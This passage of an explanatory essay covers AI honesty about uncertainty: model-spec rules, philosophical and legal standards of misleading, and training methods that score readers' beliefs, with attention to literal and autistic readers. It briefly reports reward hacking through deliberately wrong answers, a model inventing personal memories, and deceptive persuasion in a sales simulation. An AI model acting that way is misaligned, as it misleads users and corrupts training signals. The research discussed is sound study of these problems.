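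OpenAI's rule of thumb covers uncertainty that "would (or should)" change what a reader does, so it applies even when readers ignore hedges. "Might" wouldn't change what these readers do, but the doubt behind it should, so the model still has to express that doubt. The rule doesn't require the model to succeed in getting it across. OpenAI also lets a model put a single qualifier at the end of a response when it is uncertain about a significant portion of it. A reader then has to work out which claims the qualifier covers, as with "this" in the museum reply.

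These OpenAI rules come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. OpenAI updated it in December 2025, mainly to add principles for teenage users, and again in August 2026, when it clarified how models should respond to false or unsupported premises. The current wording on uncertainty may therefore differ.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that "Be honest" is a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". It also lists communicating uncertainty well among the skills that will matter more as models become more autonomous, and doubts that explicit rules can capture everything important about a model's behaviour.

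OpenAI's published test of its Model Spec doesn't measure what readers believe. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 parts of the Model Spec. A grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, uses the Model Spec and a short note on what would count as compliance to score each response five times from 1 to 7. A median of 6 or 7 is a pass. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. People checked the notes by labelling sample responses as compliant or not, but nobody reported what they believed after reading one. If the grader counts "you may want to double-check" as a warning, the response can pass even if many readers would miss it.

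### Three test cases

Invented examples show most clearly how the standards can lead to different judgments. Suppose somebody asks whether a food supplement is safe, and a model replies, "No studies show harm." The reply is true, but only because nobody has done any studies.

Most readers would assume that researchers had looked for harm and not found it. A reader might start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the supplement is harmful, then imagine a study that would detect real harm 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If such a study had found nothing, the chance of harm would fall to about 5% (0.04 ÷ 0.84). With no study, it should stay at 20%. A strictly literal reader would leave it there, and so is the only one the sentence doesn't mislead.

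By the intention standard, the answer is dishonest if the model chose the wording to reassure people, and only careless if it repeated a stock phrase. The wording "Nobody has studied whether it causes harm" would be just as true and would mislead almost nobody.

In the second case, a model tells a museum visitor that last entry is at 4 p.m. and adds, "You may want to double-check this." The model gives its claim only a 30% chance of being true, so it is using that line in place of "This is probably wrong." A reader who takes the hint might lower their estimate from 74%, the share of true claims in the earlier museum example, to 50%, which is still 20 percentage points too high. A reader who misses the hint stays at 74%, which is 44 points too high.

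Every sentence is arguably true, and the model may have meant to warn the visitor. But almost no reader would catch such a weak hint, so on any reading of Anthropic's rule, the answer conveys more confidence than the model has. OpenAI approved a similar line for a poem, but it was about a syllable count, which the user could check in a minute. Such a line would be harder to justify after a claim about a drug dose.

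The third case is an accurate answer that one reader in twenty misreads. A model writes, "Last entry is probably at 4 p.m.", gives the claim a 60% chance, and is right about such claims 60% of the time. Nineteen readers take "probably" to mean 60%, and the twentieth takes it to mean certain. The readers' average estimate is 62%, so a developer who looked only at the average would see an error of 2 points and miss the reader whose estimate is 40 points too high.

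It also matters whether the same person is misled each time. If misreadings happen at random, each reader misreads about five of 100 such answers. If they happen because one reader in twenty ignores hedges, that reader misreads all 100 and the others misread none. The total is the same, but the second pattern is much less fair, and it is the likely one if literal reading is a lasting trait.

| Case | Sentence standard | Intention standard | Belief standard |
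|---|---|---|---|
| "No studies show harm" | Passes | Depends on why the model chose the phrase | Fails for most readers, passes for a literal one |
| A hint that means "probably wrong" | Passes | Passes if the hint was a sincere warning | Fails for most readers, and worst for a literal one |
| An answer that one reader in twenty misreads | Passes | Passes | Fails for one reader in twenty |

### Whether speakers are responsible for what readers infer

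The obvious objection to judging honesty by what the reader believes is that no writer can be responsible for every inference a reader draws. Readers may be careless or make odd assumptions that the writer couldn't have guessed, and wording that helps one reader can mislead another.

On its own, the belief standard would reward lying. If a user subtracts 20 percentage points from any confidence a chatbot states, a model that is 60% sure could give that user an accurate belief by claiming to be 80% sure. If the user discovered the inflated number, they would also have less reason to trust the next one. The belief standard can therefore only supplement the other two.

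Jonathan Adler, interpreting Kant, holds that people are responsible for their own inferences. As the review of Saul's book explains this view, a speaker's duties end with what they say, and a misleader is only partly responsible for a hearer's false belief. Saul replies that a mugger is no less guilty when the victim walked through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet on show. The reviewer isn't fully convinced, because a misled hearer has to form the false belief, while a mugging victim doesn't have to do anything to be mugged.

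*Lying and Misleading in Context* (Leth, 2022) objects that if speakers were responsible only for their explicit words, and hearers for whatever they inferred, it would be practically impossible to hold speakers responsible at all.

Adler's view is also a weaker defence of a model that hints than it seems. If a speaker's duties concern only what they say, they can't take credit for a warning they left readers to infer. A reader who takes "You may want to double-check this" literally has relied on the words and made no inference at all, rather than a bad one. A developer who disowns what readers wrongly infer from "No studies show harm" can't consistently count on them to infer the doubt in a hint.

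A more moderate reply to the objection is that speakers should avoid the misreadings they can foresee. In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, a talk about statistics, Saul (2021) defines *negligent misleading* as making a claim likely to mislead without taking enough care to prevent that. In Saul's example, a public health official truthfully announces that confirmed COVID-19 rates are falling, without considering that many people don't know about a shortage of tests. Saying "No studies show harm" is the same kind of mistake.

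How much care a speaker owes depends partly on their role. Saul suggests that an unchecked false claim may be negligent when a health official makes it at a press conference, but not when a bartender makes it while chatting with a friend. Chatbots often sound as casual as the bartender, but they reach far more people than most officials do.

A model usually can't tell who will misread a particular answer, but its developer can find out how many people misread a phrase and weigh the harm to them against the inconvenience of clearer wording for everyone else. Even a small share of misreadings could justify writing "I'm not sure" instead of "might", while adding a list of sources and unchecked points would need a stronger reason.

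Sometimes the model knows that a user reads literally because the user has said so. Suppose it still writes "Last entry might be at 4 p.m." It foresees the misreading but isn't trying to cause it, so it hasn't broken Anthropic's rule against trying to create false impressions. But by Grice's definition, it hasn't implicated doubt to this reader either, so it is hard to argue that it conveyed its actual level of confidence.

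### Which reader counts in consumer law

Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers whether a claim or omission in advertising is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone. An interpretation can be reasonable even if most people don't share it, and misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough to make an advertisement deceptive.

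The FTC doesn't hold companies responsible for every misunderstanding. In a 1963 case, it said that selling Danish pastry baked in the United States isn't deceptive just because a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But when a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as children or terminally ill people, the FTC judges the claim from the perspective of a reasonable member of that group.

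The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, uses as its standard an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. Information can be misleading under the directive even if it is factually correct. When a company targets a particular group, the standard becomes the average member of that group, as in the United States.

The directive can also protect people whom a company didn't target. If a practice is likely to distort the choices only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of age, credulity, or mental or physical infirmity, and the company could reasonably have foreseen this, courts judge the practice by its effect on the average member of that group. However, the same provision allows ordinary advertising exaggeration and statements that aren't meant to be taken literally, so it doesn't help people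 who take such statements literally.

These laws cover commercial practices, and whether they apply to an ordinary chatbot answer about museum hours is a separate legal question. As standards of honesty, they fall between the intention standard and a belief standard that counts every reader. An advertiser who wrote "No studies show harm" about an untested supplement would risk breaking either law, whatever the motive. The answer that one reader in twenty misreads is a less clear case, because the FTC's statement doesn't set a percentage for a "significant minority".

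A chatbot marketed to autistic people as a communication aid would be a much easier case. The test would be how a reasonable autistic user understood its answers, and a company that relied on hints would need evidence that such users pick them up.

For a general chatbot, literal readers don't fit the legal categories well. They aren't clearly identifiable, since many autistic adults understand hints well and some non-autistic people don't. Many literal readers would also object to being called credulous or infirm. The FTC's idea of a reasonable interpretation suits them better, because it is hard to call someone unreasonable for taking "might" to mean only that a thing is possible, which is exactly what the word states. A developer could take the same approach, judging most wording by how a typical reader takes it but also checking hedges and warnings with literal readers.

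## Training a model on the beliefs its readers form

Testing hedges with literal readers would show a developer which wordings fail, but the model would still have to learn better ones. Ordinary preference training isn't designed to teach them, since it rewards the answers people like, and annotators have a small bias against hedges. In a newer approach, a reader estimates how likely a claim is to be true after reading the model's answer, and the model gets a higher reward the closer that estimate is to the truth.

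Two papers developed this idea in 2024. Both used simulated readers during training, so what the model learned depended on how those readers interpreted its wording.

### Calibration for a particular reader

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a reader function that gives a probability for each possible answer to a question. For example, a reader of the museum reply might give a 60% chance that last entry is at 4 p.m. and a 40% chance that it is at 5 p.m. A model is *linguistically calibrated* for a reader if the probabilities that reader forms from its replies are calibrated.

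This definition works for long texts, where a paragraph can contain many claims and the reader may need only one of them, perhaps days later. It also means that no model is linguistically calibrated in general, because the same paragraph may give one reader accurate beliefs and another false ones.

Band and colleagues train a model by rewarding it with the natural logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the true answer. The reward is highest, at zero, when the reader is certain of the true answer. It is −0.69 when the reader gives that answer a 50% chance, and −4.61 when the reader gives it a 1% chance.

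This reward discourages both overconfidence and excessive doubt. Suppose last entry is at either 4 or 5 p.m., and the evidence gives 4 p.m. a 60% probability.

| Chance the reader gives to 4 p.m. | Model's average reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 |
| 60% | −0.67 |
| 90% | −0.98 |
| 99% | −1.85 |

The model does best on average by leaving the reader at exactly 60%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *strictly proper*.

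### Two stages of training

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. The first stage taught it to express different levels of confidence in its claims. For each of 10,000 trivia topics, the original model wrote eight paragraphs. Claude 2 merged them into one summary, stating more confidence in claims that appeared in more of the paragraphs. Band and colleagues then trained Llama to write such summaries directly.

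In the second stage, Band and colleagues trained the model with the reward. The model wrote a paragraph on the subject of a trivia question, such as which classic book has a boy hiding in a barrel of apples. A simulated reader then listed the answers the paragraph offered and gave each a probability. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, in this case *Treasure Island*. Asking people to read tens of thousands of paragraphs would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers trained two smaller models to imitate Claude 2's judgements as a reader.

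Because of this shortcut, the simulated reader's probabilities didn't always add up to 100%, so the model might have earned a high reward by getting the reader to give high probabilities to several incompatible answers. Band and colleagues added a penalty for totals other than 100%, and another for letting the model drift too far from the first-stage model.

They then tested the result on people, who read paragraphs about 1,008 trivia questions.

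| How the model was trained | Correct answers | Readers' calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for correct answers | 59.6% | 40.4 points |
| First stage only | 57.4% | 16.3 points |
| Both stages | 60.1% | 11.6 points |

The 40-point error partly reflects the instructions. Band and colleagues told participants to ignore what they knew and to interpret the paragraphs literally. Participants therefore gave unhedged answers an almost 100% chance of being correct, so the calibration error was the share of answers that were wrong. People who read normally might have trusted those answers less.

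The difference between the last two rows better shows what the reward added. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, but the improvement was similar and clearer in a test on over 11,000 questions, where a simulated reader's error fell from 16.6 to 10.8 points. The benefit carried over only partly to other subjects. On biomedical questions, the simulated reader's error was still 34 points, compared with 62 for the model rewarded only for correct answers.

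The human readers were also an unusually uniform group. Band and colleagues tested 117 crowdworkers, kept the 15 who did best on two rounds of unambiguous examples, and later dropped five whose judgements diverged from Claude 2's. This screening helped remove careless participants, but it could also have removed careful ones who read hedges differently from most people.

Even after this selection, the simulated reader was an imperfect substitute. For the fully trained model, two people's confidence ratings correlated at 0.89, while people's ratings correlated with Claude 2's at only 0.63.

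### LACIE

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models on a simpler judgement, which was whether a listener would accept an answer. The method has four steps:

1. A speaker model, Mistral-7B, answers each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times and expresses its confidence in words.
2. Another copy of Mistral-7B acts as the listener and gives a probability that it would accept each response. The researchers remove the answer itself from the response, so that the listener has to judge by the wording.
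3. The researchers check which answers are correct and rank the outcomes. Accepting a correct answer and rejecting a wrong one are equally good. Rejecting a correct answer is worse, and accepting a wrong one is worst.
4. They train the speaker on about 14,000 pairs of responses, making the higher-ranked response in each pair more likely and the lower-ranked one less likely.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then asked five people to accept or reject a supposed teammate's answers to 100 trivia questions. They left out questions that participants already knew the answer to.

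| What participants did | Original model (79 answers) | LACIE (78 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 31 | 30 |
| Rejected a correct answer | 6 | 7 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 32 | 17 |
| Rejected a wrong or missing answer | 10 | 24 |

Participants accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model and almost as many correct ones. They still accepted 17 of the 41 wrong or missing answers.

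Five participants are too few to show much about how readers vary. The test also compared LACIE only with the original model, so part of the gain could have come from training on correct answers rather than on the listener's reactions. Results with the simulated listener suggest that the reactions mattered. When a correct answer was paired at random with a wrong one, the listener was more likely to accept the correct one in 54% of pairs with the original Mistral-7B, 58% after training on correctness alone and 74% after LACIE.

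Some of what the model learned should help literal readers. It declined to answer about 25% of questions, up from 1%, and hedged more when it was wrong. But it also learned to imply confidence by adding details and using a more authoritative tone when it was right. Asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it gave a confidence of 100% and the explanation "Pearl Harbor. Duh." A literal reader can use the percentage but may not recognize "Duh" as a sign of confidence.

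The simulated listener presumably responded to tone, so training rewarded the model for conveying confidence through tone. If the listener had ignored tone, training would not have rewarded this, and would have done more to encourage the model to state its confidence outright.

### Later methods

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to whole conversations in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. In one task, a model playing a seller tries to persuade a simulated buyer to visit a house. Before and after the conversation, another model estimates the buyer's beliefs about features such as the garage. The seller's *belief misalignment* is how much further from the truth the buyer's beliefs end up, averaged over the seller's messages.

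Belief misalignment fits a belief standard of honesty well because it counts true statements that mislead the buyer. It also matched people's judgements of deception better than the alternatives did. Across 60 conversations, its correlation with ratings from 20 people was 0.79, compared with 0.61 for counting false statements. When Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to minimise belief misalignment, the model's misalignment score was 0.11, 77.6% lower than the standard chat version's 0.49. But the trained seller did worse at its task, scoring 0.40 instead of 0.53. Both the buyer and the judge were also simulated.

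*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that changes the answer instead of the model. The system estimates how likely an answer is to be correct, finds hedges that convey about that much confidence, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. It treats the confidence a sentence conveys as a range of readers' interpretations rather than a single number. The rewriting reduced calibration error by up to 58%, but the study used three language models in place of human readers.

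### Training only the stated number

Other research scores the confidence a model states as a number, without involving readers. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic reward. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a version of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

These rewards can backfire if a model learns to answer and to state its confidence at the same time. Suppose a model is 60% sure that last entry is at 4 p.m. If it gives that answer with 60% confidence, its average Brier penalty is 0.24. If it answers "midnight" with 0% confidence, its penalty is zero, because it correctly gave a useless answer no chance of being right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this *confidence reward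 hacking* and report that it can occur on real sets of questions.

The solution is to reward correct answers as well, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does. With one point for a correct answer, the honest reply earns 0.36 on average and "midnight" earns nothing. But Tan and colleagues prove that if the Brier penalty outweighs the reward for a correct answer, a model may again score better by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

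Band and colleagues' reward avoids this problem differently. It depends on the probability that the reader gives to the *true* answer, so telling the reader only that last entry isn't at midnight earns little reward, because they still have little idea when it is.

The two approaches also correct different errors. Scoring the stated number reduces the model's own error but not the reader's misunderstanding of the model. It doesn't measure whether the reader accepts the number or has already been convinced by three confident paragraphs before it.

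Scoring the reader's belief covers both errors, but they can cancel out. If a model overstates its confidence by 20 points and the simulated reader discounts everything by 20 points, the reader's beliefs are accurate and the training changes nothing. A person who takes the model at its word would be 20 points too confident. Developers can catch this by checking both the model's stated confidence and the reader's belief against the truth.

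### Two readers and one hedge

The 100 museum claims show how the choice of reader affects what a model learns. This time, the model marks its doubtful claims with "I think" instead of "might". As before, 54 of the 60 plain claims and 20 of the 40 marked ones are true. Reader A gives the plain claims a 90% chance of being true and the "I think" claims a 50% chance. Reader B ignores "I think" and gives every claim a 90% chance.

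The table shows each reader's average log loss, which is the reward with its sign reversed, so lower is better. The last row adds a reader who ignores hedges but knows that 74% of the model's claims are true.

| Reader | Plain claims | Marked claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with "I think" | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| B, with "I think" | 0.33 | 1.20 | 0.68 |
| B, with "50% likely", if B accepts the number | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
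| Gives every claim a 74% chance | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.57 |

Replacing "I think" with "50% likely" removes the entire difference between A and B. Knowing the model's track record removes about half of it. The rest remains because readers still can't tell the reliable claims from the doubtful ones.

If a developer trains the model with Reader A, "I think" and "50% likely" get the same reward, so the reward doesn't push the model towards the number. A penalty for drifting from its earlier style, like the one Band and colleagues used, would favour whichever wording the model already used more often. With Reader B, "I think" gets no extra reward and the number gets a lot.

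The model can't solve this by choosing more carefully when to write "I think". For A to be calibrated, 90% of the plain claims and 50% of the marked ones must be true. If *h* is the share of claims that the model marks, the share of all its claims that are true is then:

0.9 × (1 − *h*) + 0.5 × *h* = 0.9 − 0.4*h*

B expects 90% of all the claims to be true, which is right only if *h* is zero. So the model can be calibrated for both readers only if it never writes "I think".

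A compromise doesn't help much either. If the model used "I think" only for claims with a 70% chance of being true, A's estimates for those claims would be 20 points too low and B's would be 20 points too high. Whatever probability the phrase marks, the two readers' errors on a marked claim add up to at least 40 points.

### Training for several kinds of reader

A developer could train on a mixture of readers, protect the reader worst served by the wording, ask users how they interpret hedges, or use wording that everyone interprets the same way.

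The first two can give different results if explicit wording is penalized. Suppose Reader A assumes the model understates its confidence and takes "50% likely" to mean 60%. If half the claims are true, the losses are as follows.

| Average log loss | "I think" | "50% likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0.693 | 0.714 |
| Reader B | 1.204 | 0.693 |
| Mixture in which one reader in 50 is like B | 0.703 | 0.713 |
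| Mixture in which one reader in 20 is like B | 0.719 | 0.713 |
| Worst-served reader | 1.204 | 0.714 |

With a mix of readers, giving the number is better than writing "I think" if more than about one reader in 26 is like B. Nobody knows the real share, and a developer who guessed too low would train the model to keep writing "I think".

The developer also has to score each reader separately, because an average interpretation can hide the few readers who are badly misled. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* instead adjusts the average interpretation to match the evidence and leaves the amount of disagreement unchanged, on the grounds that disagreement has no natural target. Its measure of how badly an answer misleads readers also gives a smaller penalty when they disagree about the wording. For literal readers, less disagreement would be a sensible target.

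A developer can protect the worst-served reader without knowing how common such readers are. But that reader could be somebody who gives every AI claim a 50% chance however it's worded, and no wording would help them. A better rule would count only the loss that different wording could avoid. In the example, "I think" gives B a loss 0.51 higher than B's best option, while "50% likely" gives A a loss only 0.02 higher than A's best option, so under this rule the model would use the number. The rule could still make answers longer for everyone to help a very small group, so a developer should limit the added length.

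A chatbot could ask users how they read hedges instead of guessing, with a question such as "If I say that something might be true, how likely do you think it is?" Users could answer without disclosing a diagnosis. But people interpret hedges differently depending on the event, so an answer about "might" in general may not predict how they would read "You might go deaf." And if B takes every common hedge to mean 90%, none of them will convey 50%, so the model will need to give a number anyway. Personalised hedges would also mislead anyone to whom the user forwarded the answer.

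Wording that everyone interprets the same way avoids most of these problems. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) supports the general idea with a simulation in which a speaker describes one of five pictures by its colour, its shape or both. One type of speaker assumed a literal listener and so gave more detail. The other expected the listener to work out what a shorter description left unsaid.

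| Pictures identified correctly | Literal listener | Listener who reasons about the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter descriptions | 80.5% | 81.2% |
| More explicit descriptions | 85.5% | 85.6% |

The explicit descriptions helped both listeners and almost eliminated the gap between them, though they were only slightly longer, averaging 1.24 words instead of 1.09. However, the extra detail helped partly because the listeners had learned the words imperfectly, and the experiment did not test confidence. The research on climate reports also showed that not everyone takes a number at face value.

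The best default is probably a short explicit statement such as "about 50% likely", because it depends least on guesses about who is reading. A good test of that default would be to measure, for the readers it serves worst, how much error in their beliefs better wording would have prevented. Users who dislike numbers could ask for something else.

### Whether a simulated literal reader is a stereotype

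If developers create Reader B by telling a language model to answer as an autistic person, its answers could reflect the model's assumptions about autism more than how autistic people read. Similarly, models can give different advice when a user discloses that they are autistic.

Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) show some of those assumptions in *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*. In each of 120 simulations, they had GPT-4o-mini play four students working on a group assignment, one of whom was described as "autistic". Each student had this label in a quarter of the simulations. The researchers questioned the characters after each conversation.

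The non-autistic characters reported difficulties in 58% of their conversations with the autistic character and 43% of those with each other. The autistic character blamed difficulties on the other person not being autistic 76% of the time, while the others blamed the character's autism 35% of the time. GPT-4o-mini often described the autistic character as struggling with social cues and depending on the others' patience and support. Park and colleagues conclude that the model treats autistic people as socially dependent.

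Some of their questions may have encouraged this by asking directly whether autism had affected the conversation. The study also tested one older model and didn't examine how the characters interpreted hedges. But the characters' other personal details stayed the same across the simulations, so the results still show how much one word can change a simulated person. A simulated autistic reader might miss every hint, including hints that most autistic adults understand, and a model trained on that reader might learn to over-explain everything.

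The best reply is to simulate a way of reading instead of a type of person. Reader B can be defined by the rule "ignore 'I think'", with no diagnosis, age or personality. Other simulated readers could take "might" to cover anything up to certainty, give plain claims a 50% chance until the writer states some confidence, or apply a closing "double-check this" to the whole answer. Band and colleagues did something similar to score biographies, giving Claude 2 a short list of phrases with a probability for each, such as 30% for "possible" and 75% for "likely". A developer could write several such lists and see which wordings work with all of them.

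Explicit rules are easy to inspect and change, but they may still be inaccurate, so someone has to check whether real people follow them. Park and colleagues likewise say that any study of whether a model can simulate a group should include members of that group.

A good simulated reader doesn't guarantee good writing, either. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) reports that a model that judged an item correctly as a listener was generally no more likely to succeed as a speaker on the same item. Developers therefore need to test what the trained model writes, as well as how well the simulated reader understands it.

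### Whether the model would learn to persuade

A model rewarded for changing people's beliefs might become manipulative, and the risk is serious if the reward is for being believed. For example, a model that earned a point whenever a reader accepted its answer would learn to sound certain about everything.

Scoring readers' beliefs against the truth changes the model's incentive by penalizing it for making readers overconfident. If a model moves a reader from 50% to 99% confidence in a false claim, its log loss rises from 0.69 to 4.61. Even if the claim has a 90% chance of being true, moving the reader from 90% to 99% raises the average loss from 0.33 to 0.47. LACIE also ranks acceptance of a wrong answer as the worst outcome.

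Abdulhai and colleagues compared the two incentives in the house-selling task. The table shows three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained with the same method but different rewards.

| What the training rewarded | Task success | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Fewer false beliefs | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The sellers trained to avoid creating false beliefs were about as successful as the one trained only for success, and they misled the buyer less. The results varied a lot between conversations, and the buyers were simulated, so the evidence is encouraging but limited.

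Some risks remain even when the score depends on whether readers' beliefs are true. If the answer key is wrong, the model scores higher by convincing readers of the mistake. Many questions about politics or personal choices have no answer key, so developers should leave them out of this kind of training.

A model could also give people true beliefs by making false or misleading statements. The original Mistral-7B sometimes invented personal memories, such as learning about Pearl Harbor at school, to support its answers. If a simulated listener found such a story convincing, LACIE's ranking would reward it whenever the answer was correct. Developers therefore still need to penalise false sentences and attempts to mislead, as well as scoring the reader's final belief.

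The model might also learn a phrase that makes the simulated reader's estimates more accurate but means nothing to people. Band and colleagues reduce this risk by penalizing the model for drifting from the first-stage model. Testing the finished model on people who had no part in its training is a more direct safeguard.

### How autistic readers differ, and testing with real people

Autistic adults' scores on Wilson and Bishop's original test varied widely, so even an accurate model of one autistic reader could be wrong about another. Training on an average of very different readers might not help any of them.

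This is a good argument against building a single "autistic mode", but it doesn't rule out training on several ways of reading. Developers could group readers by how they interpret wording, whatever their diagnosis, and score each group separately. They would still need to recruit autistic people, or they could miss ways of reading that are more common among them. They should also recruit autistic people with language impairments or learning disabilities, whom earlier studies mostly left out.

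The groups of readers would have to be much larger than in the 2024 studies. Suppose one person in 20 ignores hedges. A random group of five people, the number in LACIE's test, has a 23% chance of including someone who does. A group of ten, the number whose judgements Band and colleagues kept, has a 40% chance. It takes about 60 people to reach 95%, and one such reader is too few to measure anything reliably. A short screening quiz could find more of them, as long as researchers used it to include unusual readers instead of excluding them.

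People can't read every training example, but they don't need to. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Ask recruited readers how likely they think various claims are, using plain assertions, hedges and percentages.
2. Build several simulated readers from the patterns in their answers, and check that each one predicts the estimates of people it wasn't based on.
3. Train the model, scoring each simulated reader's beliefs against the truth.
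4. Show the trained model's answers to new people, autistic and non-autistic, and measure each person's errors separately.
5. If some people still form inaccurate beliefs, add their way of reading to the simulated readers and train again.

The fourth step is essential because training changes how the model writes, so a simulated reader that was accurate for the old hedges may be wrong about the new ones. Researchers should also check the results for the worst-served tenth of readers, because the average can improve while those readers gain nothing.
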